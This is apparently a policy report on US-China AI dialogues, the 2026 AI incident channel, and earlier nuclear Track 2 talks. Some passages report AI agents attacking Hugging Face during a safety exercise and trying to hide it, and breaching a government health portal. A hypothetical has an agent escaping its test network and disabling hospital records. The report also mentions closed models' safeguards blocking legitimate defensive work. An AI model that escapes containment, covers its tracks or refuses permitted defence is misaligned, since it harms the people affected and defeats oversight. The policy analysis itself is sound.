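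Serving officials can say whether their ministry would accept an idea, and can act on it without waiting to be briefed. This matters because several agencies in each country handle AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that approval by the two presidents yields only "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise the next step. A Track 1.5 meeting could help if it included those agencies, but officials who handle trade or local investment cannot speak for the people who would test a dangerous model.

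Officials also bring their governments' disputes into talks. Four people who attended the official Geneva talks of May 2024 told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan said that the Chinese "naturally" regard an American proposal to limit any capability as "a trap". Officials who suspect a trap are unlikely to speculate openly about what their country might give up, especially when state television is covering the event.

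Both sides also use such meetings to learn about each other. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former officials thought the government talks would give Washington insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. This is a good argument to use with sceptics in Congress, but Chinese security officials can read it too, and it gives them a reason to send people who know little or will say little.

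### Choosing a format

Organisers can keep a meeting's discussions confidential and still make the meeting public afterwards. Shanahan and his colleague spoke to DefenseScoop before they left for Thailand, on condition that the article appeared after the meeting. They withheld the other participants' names and what was said, but disclosed the subject and which part of the American government they were briefing. If the companies in Geneva had done the same, a hostile journalist would have had less to expose. However, some participants, especially Chinese ones, may refuse to come if they know that an article will follow.

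Participants with access to officials find it harder to be independent of them. Pentagon officials met the Americans in the Thailand group because they knew them, but people who rely on old colleagues for a hearing may avoid proposals those colleagues would find foolish. The trade dialogue benefited from the practical knowledge of people who make chips, who know which rules work. They also have money at stake, though not always in the way one would expect, since some Chinese suppliers have gained customers because of American restrictions. Organisers can't remove such interests, but they can publish the list of participants, as the National Committee did for the Chinese delegation, so that officials can consider those interests when judging the advice.

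An agreed text is easy to pass on to a minister, but participants have to remove whatever would embarrass either side. In a discussion of acceptable error rates in the Thailand series, a Chinese official suggested a safety level of 75 per cent. When the Americans asked whether he could accept a 25 per cent risk of an accident, he asked what the result would be: "One dead American?" He may have been joking. At that rate, a weapon used ten times would have a 94 per cent chance of at least one accident. No such figure appears in the 22 practices, but the Americans learned from the exchange that the two sides might mean very different things by "safe", which an agreed text could not have shown them.

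## The official dialogue and incident channel of 2026

American and Chinese officials resumed talks on AI in New York on 20 September 2026, more than two years after the Geneva round. Within a week, Trump and Xi agreed to set up an incident channel for serious AI accidents and attacks. In November, Bessent reported a further understanding that humans must be involved in military decisions. The announcements contain no rules for using the channel, and the military understanding rests on Bessent's account.

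### From Beijing to Washington

Concordia AI reported that after the Beijing summit in May, Bessent called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the summit's three most important achievements, alongside those on trade and investment. The Chinese statement was much more reserved. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 19 May that the presidents had "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments on this issue". He did not specify any topics or a date.

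Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they started after about eighteen. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the two sides would meet shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. They would discuss the risks of frontier models and the tensions caused by competition between the two countries.

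The meeting took place during trade consultations. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation, and Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, represented the United States. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions the AI discussion in one sentence at the end and names no technical experts on either side. The Americans made at least one specific proposal, which Bessent called a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to the Associated Press's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026).

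Four days later, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", and that China wanted the same. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" Hours later, Xi stood beside him at the White House and said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts these remarks with what Bessent was doing in private. The White House announced the dialogue and the channel late on 25 September. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications.

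### Two names for one dialogue

The American announcement is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The table takes the American wording from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and the Chinese wording from Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
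|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "a dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI)" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November" |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a communication channel for AI-related incidents" |

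Apart from the name, the texts match closely, which suggests officials negotiated them together. Both refer to the "next" meeting, so both governments count the New York meeting as the first. China's commerce ministry said so on 24 September. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* calls the November talks inaugural, which fits neither text.

Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The White House said the two countries had agreed to use his term, and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like it. China's foreign ministry said only that it "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Chinese officials have continued to say "AI", and the Express Tribune's report of the Chinese statement gives the dialogue's name as the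 "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

The Super Intelligence Dialogue and the China-U.S. AI Dialogue are therefore the same talks. Having two names does no harm while Washington uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, but it could cause trouble if a later administration went back to the usual meaning, AI far beyond human ability. An American official who wanted to keep an accident quiet could then argue that the channel didn't apply because the accident involved an ordinary agent, not a super intelligence. A Chinese official could not make that argument, because the Chinese text covers any AI.

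### Why both governments moved

Fear of hacking was the main reason the two governments resumed talks. American officials had told the Los Angeles Times that Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments, and when the ministry confirmed the dialogue in May, the South China Morning Post (2026) also cited shared concern about misuse of powerful systems. By September, Bessent was talking about uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

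Neither government wants terrorists or criminals to have such abilities, but China would have to give up more to stop them, because Chinese companies publish the leading open-weight models. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University evidently anticipated this. In a 14 May article that Concordia AI summarised, she supported cooperation on cyberattacks and loss of control but warned against making AI security "an all-purpose justification" for restricting open-source models, civilian AI and scientific exchange.

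The summer's accidents gave the talks a more urgent subject. The best-known is the July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a safety exercise and tried to hide. According to VOA, Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. As an American ally, Australia had little reason to suspect an American attack, but Beijing would have found it much harder to believe that a similar breach was not one.

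The Hugging Face case also helped China's argument for open models. The company's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council that when his team tried to defend itself with closed American models, the models' safeguards blocked the work. The team used an open Chinese model instead. The case makes it harder to treat open-weight models purely as a danger, although it is one company's experience and the American developers could fix the problem by loosening restrictions for trusted defenders.

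Chinese commentators had a more flattering explanation for Washington's interest in the talks. According to Asia Times (2026), they said Washington feared losing the AI race, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in Shanghai on 17 July. The dates don't support this, since Trump and Xi had already agreed to the talks two months earlier. Beijing also had reasons that had little to do with safety. Talks between equal powers suit a government that complains of containment, and Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in Washington.

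### An agent shuts down a hospital network

Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the channel would probably deal with incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that closes a hospital. Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent's hacking ability on a Friday night. The agent escapes its practice network, finds a flaw in hospital software, and shuts down the patient records of twelve hospitals in Chengdu. Ambulances go elsewhere and surgeons postpone operations. The hours in the table are invented.

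| Hour | Step | No public rule on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The hospitals detect the failure | How their evidence would reach a foreign company that might recognise its own agent |
| 9 | The company finds out what its agent did and tells the US government | A reporting deadline that applies in both countries |
| 12 | American officials decide whether to notify China | Which incidents are serious enough, and whose agent it is |
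| 14 | Washington sends a message | What it must contain and who in Beijing may see it |
| 16 | Beijing replies | How soon it must answer, and whether it must hold back from retaliating meanwhile |

The September announcements don't settle any of the points in the last column. Berkowitz (2026) noted at the time, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that nobody had explained what would trigger the channel or what each side would tell the other. On 10 November, Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

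Nine hours is optimistic for the first two steps. The hospitals can't see what caused the damage, and the company that can find the cause may not know there was any damage. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the Hugging Face attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July, nine days after it began. A similar delay in Chengdu could leave Chinese investigators examining an American program inside a Chinese hospital for nine days, with logs that someone or something had falsified.

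Even after the company understands what happened, it may wait to report it, because its lawyers will worry about claims from patients and its managers will want to be certain before they tell the government that their product has attacked China. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Delo pointed out that no federal law requires American developers to do this.

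The experts who spoke to VOA would set different thresholds for a warning. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. By that standard, Washington should warn Beijing as soon as the company knows that its agent has entered the hospitals' network, perhaps before anything breaks. Chan's standard requires serious harm, so the warning would come after the records were gone. A low threshold gives the other side more time but also produces many more messages, because agents use the internet constantly and will often access things without permission. Officials who receive many trivial warnings may stop reading them carefully. Bessent's phrase, incidents that could affect national security, leaves it unclear whether twelve civilian hospitals would count.

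Officials would also have to decide whose agent it is. In this scenario the developer, the operator and the test are all American. But someone in Brazil could use a Chinese open-weight model to set up an agent that then disables hospitals in Ohio. Beijing could truthfully say that no Chinese company had taken part. American officials might still expect a warning if the Chinese developer had noticed the same behaviour in its own tests.

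The message could follow the short form that Qi Haotian of Peking University proposed in June. To help the hospitals, though, Washington would also have to describe the software flaw that the agent used. If American hospitals run the same software, the warning would give a rival government a working way to attack them. One leaked or misused message might end the channel. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful during a period of tension, but that its survival depends on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

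Beijing's reply depends on whether it believes the message, which depends partly on how reliably American companies report. Suppose Chinese officials initially put the chance of an accident at 70 per cent, and expect Washington to send a warning after 80 per cent of accidents and a false one after 40 per cent of deliberate attacks. A warning then raises the probability of an accident to 82 per cent (0.56 divided by 0.68), and silence lowers it to 44 per cent (0.14 divided by 0.32). If companies report so slowly that Washington can warn Beijing after only 40 per cent of accidents, a warning is as likely after an attack as after an accident, and Beijing's estimate stays at 70 per cent whether or not it receives one.

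These numbers are made up, but they show a danger in opening the channel before domestic reporting works. Chinese officials would read little into silence from Washington if there were no channel, but once there is one, they may take silence as a sign of guilt when an American company's lawyers are still drafting its report.

Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government behind a deliberate attack would be unlikely to use the channel honestly, so it is mainly useful for accidents and for attacks by criminals. Sisson also thinks both leaders should quickly be told of any incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly important infrastructure. Lower-level officials should handle most incidents, since they can admit uncertainty without making a presidential statement.

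Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. A government needs at least five people working 40-hour weeks to staff one desk around the clock. It needs at least ten if it wants both an engineer who can read logs and an official who speaks the other side's language on duty at all times. This is a small expense for either country. The American team would fit naturally into CAISI, but CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which enforces the chip controls, and Chinese officials may not want to send details of their weaknesses there.

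### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

In a New York speech before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the meeting would advance the dialogue, The Straits Times reported. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

Bessent went to Shenzhen, but the accounts of 19 November don't make clear whether officials held a separate round of the dialogue there or who attended. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) covers only the presidents' meeting and mentions neither a session of the dialogue nor the incident channel. According to Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains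 under human control". The two sides also agreed to write an action plan for a constructive relationship of strategic stability, a phrase that also appears in The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), published in May. The plan could include the AI talks, but Xinhua doesn't list its contents.

Bessent announced a more specific result on CNBC the next day. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he rephrased this as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The quotations come from AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report.

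The three versions differ in scope. Taken literally, the first would require a human to take part whenever army software reroutes a fuel truck. The second and third apply only to "major" actions, so they might let a drone fire on a patrol boat by itself if nobody called the attack major. The third covers only the launch of an operation, not what the machines do afterwards. All three require a human to be "involved", which would include an officer who presses a button because a screen prompts him to. That is a weaker requirement than the "control" over nuclear decisions that both governments put in writing in 2024.

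No written statement issued after the talks mentioned the agreement, according to VOA. Xinhua's account supports part of it. It reports that Xi spoke of human control, but as his own opinion about all AI, and it doesn't mention military decisions or say that Trump agreed. Bessent probably didn't invent the agreement, because Chinese diplomats had said similar things about weapons earlier in the year and Beijing would lose little by repeating them to Trump. But if the two countries later disagree about a particular weapon, they will have no agreed text to refer to.

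Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so it can decide faster than its opponents. He fears that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure will come to rely on AI recommendations. He said there are too few detailed scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war, and he would like experts to develop more. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams have played through some in private, and this is one case where publishing more might help.

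Trump had meanwhile rejected global rules for AI. In September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States opposed any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and in Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). At the APEC summit there, he also said "we have to be careful". His position is consistent if he objects to international bodies and limits on American companies but not to a private promise between two leaders. It still limits what Bessent can offer. China wants the United Nations to have the central role in AI governance, and Guo Jiakun called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" towards global governance, which Trump says he will not accept.

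The presidents will next meet in mid-December at Trump's Doral resort in Miami. The Reuters report in AsiaOne mentions only trade topics for the meeting: the tariff cuts and the future of the truce.

### Did unofficial participants shape the agenda?

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has the best claim to have anticipated the channel. On 12 May, the day before Trump arrived in Beijing, she published an article warning that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. Concordia AI's English summary lists "communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents" among her proposals, and four months later Xinhua announced "a communication channel for AI-related incidents".

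Her claim passes the first test, because the article came before the agreement. The similar wording is weak evidence, since one phrase is Concordia's paraphrase and both are ordinary ways to describe a hotline. Governments have had hotlines since the 1960s, and anybody who read about Hugging Face could have thought of one for AI. Bessent also says that the Americans proposed the mechanism, so the idea would have had to pass from a Chinese scholar to the US Treasury. That is possible, because Xiao had spent years in meetings with former American officials, but there is no direct evidence that it happened and no known testimony from anyone in the talks. Her writing could more easily have helped in Beijing, by giving Chinese officials a reason to accept the proposal.

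Among other Chinese experts, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at Davos in January for official AI talks to resume, and Fu Ying, speaking in Munich in February, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks. They may have been helping to persuade their government to talk, or showing foreigners that it was already willing. The second explanation is at least as likely, since the official People's Daily also described AI safety as a shared challenge just before the summit.

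The governments mostly did not follow Sun Chenghao's proposals. In May he wanted the two countries to bring other nuclear powers into the 2024 commitment and to work out detailed procedures for it. In Shenzhen they did neither. As Bessent described it, they extended the principle to other military decisions in a sentence or two. The June report by Xiao and colleagues came after the presidents had decided to talk, and its introduction starts from that decision, so it could at most have influenced what officials discussed in September.

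Similarities on the Western side are no stronger as evidence of influence. On 23 September, Amodei asked the Security Council for a global system of AI alerts, and Altman asked for fast, shared incident reporting. The Associated Press had reported Bessent's proposal by then, so the speeches cannot have inspired it, though the two men may have spoken to officials privately before that. Roytburg noticed that Xi's words about human control echoed what Yoshua Bengio and others had told the Council the day before. But Xi had accepted nearly the same phrase for nuclear weapons in 2024, so he had no need to borrow it.

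Unofficial organisers had access to officials. Bessent gave his November speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, whose dialogue had recommended official talks on AI safety a year earlier. The speech shows that he thought the audience worth addressing, but it is little evidence of whether he had read the dialogue's recommendation.

### Is this the limit?

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear, according to VOA. Much of the evidence supports him. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* judged the Washington summit more pomp than substance. Trump says he wants to leave AI where it is. Bessent, the American most involved in the talks, said after Shenzhen that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.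 Only days before, China's commerce and foreign ministries had objected to the latest chip rule. Given this mistrust, the two governments are unlikely to open their laboratories to inspection.

Other Americans worry about a much larger danger than the accidents the channel is meant for. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that he could hardly imagine people keeping control of AI a thousand times smarter than they are. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared his essay and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. A channel for reporting accidents could at most help the two governments avoid a conflict over a smaller accident before then, and would not prevent the loss of control they fear.

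Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic goal for now is a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them within its own system. Analysts quoted by CBS News valued the working groups that the September summit set up because they could keep disputes from getting worse. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times after Shenzhen that the presidents had reached their understandings and that working teams should now put them into practice. McGuire himself accepts that dialogue can help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure.

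McGuire is probably right about large agreements, at least under these two presidents. But the gaps in the hospital scenario are small and practical, and the two governments could fill them without trusting each other much more than they do now. They could agree on a threshold for warnings and a one-page form, and each could hire ten people to watch for messages, without settling anything about chips or who is ahead. Requiring companies to report quickly would be harder in Washington, where Trump resists new rules for AI developers, but the rest of the channel depends on those reports.

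## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Governments have often taken up a subject after an unofficial dialogue discussed it, but there is rarely good evidence that the dialogue was the reason. The table compares the AI dialogues with two older ones on nuclear weapons: the Soviet–American talks that preceded the ABM Treaty, and a series of American and Chinese meetings in Beijing and Hawaii. The American and Chinese meetings are a useful comparison because they ran for 15 years without leading to regular official talks. The fifth column lists what came after each dialogue, whether or not the dialogue contributed to it.

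| Dialogue | Participants | Link to government | Product | Official result that followed | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pugwash and the Soviet–American study group, from 1957 | Scientists | Soviet members had access to their leaders | Papers on missile defence | ABM Treaty, 1972 | Moderate |
| US–China nuclear meetings, 2004–19 | Officials and officers in a private capacity, weapons scientists, scholars | The Pentagon paid, and Chinese nuclear forces took part | Shared vocabulary, briefings | None | None |
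| Military AI series that met in Thailand, from about 2018 | Former officers and officials, technical experts | Americans briefed the Pentagon | 22 testing practices | None known | Weak |
| Brookings–Tsinghua, from 2019 | Former officials, scholars, Chinese military professors | Close in Beijing, variable in Washington | Two glossaries, proposals for both armed forces | Lima statement, 2024 | Weak |
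| Company staff in Geneva, 2023 | Staff of three Western companies, Chinese experts | Organisers told the governments beforehand | None known | None known | None |
| Scientists' meetings (IDAIS), from 2023 | AI scientists | Some contact with Chinese officials | Five statements | Ministers' statement in Seoul, 2024, without China | Weak |
| Digital economy, eighth round, 2025 | Former officials, scholars, people from industry | Recommendations to both governments | One agreed text | Official AI talks, 2026 | Weak |

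### Which claims pass the three tests

None of the main claims of influence passes all three tests. The ABM Treaty comes closest.

| Claimed effect | Did the idea come first? | Does the text match in its particulars? | Do officials confirm the link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Yes | Partly | No, only participants |
| AI on the Woodside agenda, 2023 | Not shown | No text to compare | No, only an unnamed participant |
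| Resumed military contacts, 2023 | No | No text to compare | Yes |
| "Explicit human approval" in the Seoul statement, 2024 | Yes | Yes, in one phrase | No |
| Lima statement, 2024 | Not shown | No | No, only participants and a funder |
| Official AI talks, 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| Incident channel, 2026 | Yes | No | No |

The only confirmation from an official that Track 2 ideas reached formal negotiations concerns military talks rather than AI. Beijing cut off direct talks between the two armed forces after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Sarah Beran was then the top China official on the National Security Council. In KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), she recalls that American officials used Track 2 dialogues to float ideas about how the talks might resume, at what level and on which topics. They then took the ideas into formal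 negotiations, and Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside to restart the talks.

Beran took part in the official side of the work, so she is a better witness than most. She also has some stake in the story, as the incoming president of the National Committee on U.S.–China Relations, which runs several Track 2 dialogues. By her account, the ideas came from the government and the dialogues were a way to try them out on the Chinese, so the case fails the first test.

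A second example dates from 2020, when some Chinese officers apparently believed that an American attack in the South China Sea was imminent. A former American official told Founders Pledge that Chinese officials signalled this fear through unofficial dialogues, and that it reached the Pentagon's leaders, who telephoned Beijing to deny any such plan. General Mark Milley's reassurance to his Chinese counterpart is public knowledge, but the account of the dialogues' role rests on one unnamed source. If both accounts are right, officials have found these dialogues useful for carrying messages that they could not easily send themselves.

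Jack Shanahan, the retired general from the Thailand series, makes a larger claim. He told KPBS that the Lima statement "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level". His is another participant's account, like Kahl's and Forrest's, and it adds no support from a document or an official. The word "only" is also hard to accept because Sullivan had publicly proposed a broader commitment 17 months before Lima.

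### Four conditions for success

People mostly write about dialogues they consider important, so a condition that successful dialogues share may be just as common among forgotten ones. This makes it hard to tell whether a narrow subject, stable teams, technical knowledge and a government ready to listen make a dialogue more productive, though all four sound sensible. Guides for organisers recommend practices of this sort. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) based their recommendations in *International AI safety dialogues* on comparable past events, the literature on Track 2 and their own experience.

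The nuclear meetings in Beijing and Hawaii satisfied the first three conditions but did not lead to official talks. *Taking Stock* (Roberts 2020) collects assessments of them from both countries. The American sponsor, the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, spent about $5 million on the 22 meetings. Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general, writes there that almost the same group met twice a year. Attendance in Beijing grew from 29 in 2004 to more than 80, and from 2009 included officers of the force that operates China's nuclear missiles. One of the country's leading nuclear scientists briefed the Americans on the modernisation of China's arsenal.

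The participants learned a lot about each other's thinking. According to Yao, the Americans stopped questioning whether China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first was genuine, though they still doubted it would hold in extreme circumstances. But Beijing kept refusing regular official talks, and in 2020 Washington formally ended the series, citing this refusal and the falling rank of the Chinese participants.

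Evidence of a rapid Chinese nuclear build-up appeared soon afterwards. Santoro (2022), in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, recalls that Chinese experts had said Beijing meant to keep its arsenal at a minimum level. They may not have known about the plans, they may not have been free to mention them, or policy may have changed later. In any case, years of well-informed talks had not prepared the Americans for the most important development in the subject under discussion.

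Talks may not need a narrow subject. The nuclear meetings took on more topics after 2009, and Yao calls the following years their "golden times". The digital-economy dialogue covered chips, AI and mobile networks in one round and still produced specific requests. But it helps to work on something definite. According to a commentary in China-US Focus, the most productive talks on military AI will probably be unofficial ones about "practice rather than principles", with crisis simulations especially valuable. The scientists' red lines are far less definite. They apply to every AI system in the world, and nobody has yet agreed how to test for most of them.

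Stable teams help when people must learn each other's vocabulary, as the Brookings and Tsinghua teams did. They matter less when a leader already wants a result. In 1986, American seismologists were working in Kazakhstan within two months of their agreement, though earlier contacts between the scientists may have helped. The company staff who met in Geneva are known to have met only twice, and they produced nothing public. The main Chinese developers were also missing from those meetings, so it is impossible to say whether their absence or the lack of a stable team hurt more.

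Some products require technical knowledge. Diplomats alone could not have written the 22 testing practices or installed seismic stations. Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, complained that most participants in recent AI dialogues came from foreign policy and the military, with few technical experts or company representatives. But the scientists' meetings have had the most distinguished experts of any of the dialogues, and no government is known to have adopted their list. The Brookings–Tsinghua glossaries needed lawyers and policy specialists at least as much as engineers.

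Technical expertise can also be wasted if the other side sends nobody who can answer it. The Carnegie Endowment blames the disappointing official talks of 2024 partly on a mismatch between the delegations. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted. This account simplifies the contrast a little, because the Chinese delegation also included the science and industry ministries.

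The cases give the most support to the condition that a government be ready to listen, but the argument is circular if a government is called ready only because it later agreed. Gorbachev's interest was visible in advance, because he had stopped Soviet nuclear tests before the seismologists arrived. Beijing's readiness was harder to judge in 2013. After Xi met President Barack Obama that year, Chinese experts told the Americans that official nuclear talks might soon be possible, and several said they would recommend them. According to Santoro, Beijing continued to refuse. The experts were well connected, but they had misjudged their own government and could not change its mind.

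Leaders' readiness is not enough for AI, because officials below them have to do the work. The Asia Society names nine American bodies that help govern frontier AI, and finds that none is clearly responsible for testing models, deciding on their release, or talking with rivals about risk. China has a similar problem among its ministries. Participants in a dialogue can therefore submit an excellent proposal for model testing and find that no office is responsible for it.

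But this condition applies only to official results, and dialogues can also produce unofficial ones. The Shanghai AI Laboratory tested for self-replication without waiting for a treaty, and a company could likewise adopt one of the scientists' proposals.

### Objections and replies

The Chinese participants depend on the state, as many American sceptics point out. Lawfare explains that Chinese experts may advise within permitted limits but do not put independent pressure on the government, and Founders Pledge assumes that they attend only with the Communist Party's permission. This dependence doesn't mean that they only recite policy. Roberts, who attended most of the nuclear meetings, says that in the middle years of those meetings each side described the debates among its own experts. Xiao and Sun of Tsinghua have disagreed in print about military AI.

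Such people can still be useful as intermediaries. A scholar whom the foreign ministry trusts can get a new idea to an official quickly, though he cannot campaign for it if the official says no. The objection is therefore strong against plans that rely on Chinese experts to change their leaders' minds, but weak against plans that use them to explain ideas and gauge reactions to them.

People in both countries worry about intelligence gathering in these dialogues. One of Founders Pledge's interviewees said that some were "stacked with collectors" from China's Ministry of State Security. Chinese experts in the nuclear meetings defended secrecy by arguing that a small arsenal is safer when a stronger rival knows less about it. Santoro answers the American worry by pointing out that the United States already publishes most of what its experts say, while China publishes little, so the US government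 gains from almost anything it hears.

His reply works less well for AI. Chinese developers publish their models, and the most valuable American secrets are unpublished training methods. *Topics for Track IIs*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, warns that participants might spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems or accidentally reveal their own side's abilities. Organisers can exclude subjects that carry these risks, and most already do by concentrating on definitions, accidents and crisis procedures. The risks are harder to avoid in joint work on testing models for hacking ability.

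A related risk is that the dialogues spread false information. During the Cold War, the Soviet and East German security services put money and agents into Western peace movements, and one Reagan administration official suspected Pugwash of being "an unwitting tool of the Kremlin, if not worse". Founders Pledge recommends debriefing participants and comparing what they heard in different dialogues, but admits that there is little coordination between the dialogues. Participants in three dialogues could therefore hear the same false claim about Chinese capabilities, and their reports could be mistaken for independent confirmation.

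Some evidence supports the charge that talks delay controls, but it concerns talks between presidents. The delays that Trump has described were meant to protect his summits and the trade truce. There is no known case of the Commerce Department holding back a rule because of an unofficial meeting of academics.

Participants overstate their influence, and the organisers' discretion makes it hard to correct them. Brookings says it kept its dialogue quiet partly so that the two governments could gain confidence in dealing with each other directly. That may be good diplomacy, but it leaves outsiders with nothing to check. Santoro, who has organised such dialogues, is more candid than most. He writes that the question of whether the nuclear meetings moved the governments closer to official talks or were mere "talk shops" is "most certainly unanswerable".

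Most existing evaluations come from insiders, so independent ones would help. Santoro and Gromoll, who wrote *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (2020), had both taken part in the nuclear meetings, and the Pentagon agency that paid for the meetings also sponsored the study. Wheeler's *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China* (2014) advised Americans to continue but not to expect too much. His employer, the Institute for Defense Analyses, had convened some of the meetings. On the Chinese side, Li (2011), a Tsinghua professor who once worked at a nuclear weapons institute, wrote that the test-ban negotiations of 1994 to 1996 had shown the importance of nuclear exchanges. He counted official negotiations among those exchanges, so his example provides little evidence about the unofficial ones.

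In a rare statistical study of conflict mediation, the political scientist Tobias Böhmelt found that official mediation was about 1.2 times as effective when unofficial efforts supported it, according to Founders Pledge. Mediators may be more likely to add unofficial efforts when the parties already want to settle, which would produce the same figure even if those efforts did nothing. Founders Pledge rightly calls the finding weak evidence, although it favours the dialogues that Founders Pledge funds.

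Some critics fear that unofficial talks lead to too many binding limits, while others fear that they become a comfortable substitute for such limits. The Pentagon agency partly accepted the second argument in 2020 when it ended the nuclear series, saying that China's growing arsenal called for official talks instead. Even without the series, no dedicated official dialogue on nuclear strategy had begun by the end of 2022. This single case suggests, but cannot prove, that Beijing had reasons to refuse official talks besides the availability of unofficial ones.

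*AI Dialogue with China*, from the American think tank R Street Institute, raises the opposite concern. It welcomes talks but warns that they can drift into binding constraints, which give a country that cheats an advantage over one that honours them. This is a serious argument against a treaty without verification, but a weak one against glossaries and testing practices, which bind nobody. It also does not rule out an incident channel, since a government that sends an honest warning usually benefits from it too.

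Changes of government in Washington waste some of what officials learn. Yao dates the decline of the nuclear meetings to Trump taking office in 2017. The official AI talks lapsed when he returned, and by 2025 even AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, said they might have stalled. Some participants told KPBS that his administration pays less attention to Track 2 than its predecessors did.

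Unofficial teams can preserve the knowledge in the meantime. Brookings (2025) noted that its dialogue had kept consistent teams through two American administrations. But a team full of former Democratic officials may be unable to pass that knowledge to a Republican White House. Founders Pledge finds a slight liberal bias in some dialogues and recommends including more conservatives. Continuity can also fail in Beijing, even without a change of leader. The rank of Chinese participants in the nuclear meetings fell sharply from 2018.

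### Controls and meetings, by date

If chip controls usually stopped dialogue, the months after each new rule should be quiet. They were not.

| Change in the rules | Meetings in the same month or soon afterwards |
|---|---|
| October 2022: first American chip controls | December 2022 and February 2023: digital-economy dialogue, online |
| October 2023: tighter American chip controls | October: scientists near Oxford, company staff in Geneva. November: Biden and Xi agree to official AI talks |
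| December 2024: wider American controls, Chinese ban on three metals | February 2025: Brookings–Tsinghua in Munich |
| April 2025: Chinese licences for seven rare earths | July 2025: scientists in Shanghai |
| 9 October 2025: Chinese controls on foreign goods containing rare earths | 28–31 October: digital-economy dialogue in Beijing. 30 October: trade truce |
| January 2026: United States allows H200 sales | February 2026: Brookings–Tsinghua in Munich |
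| 16 November 2026: American limits on renting out chips abroad | 19 November: Trump and Xi in Shenzhen |

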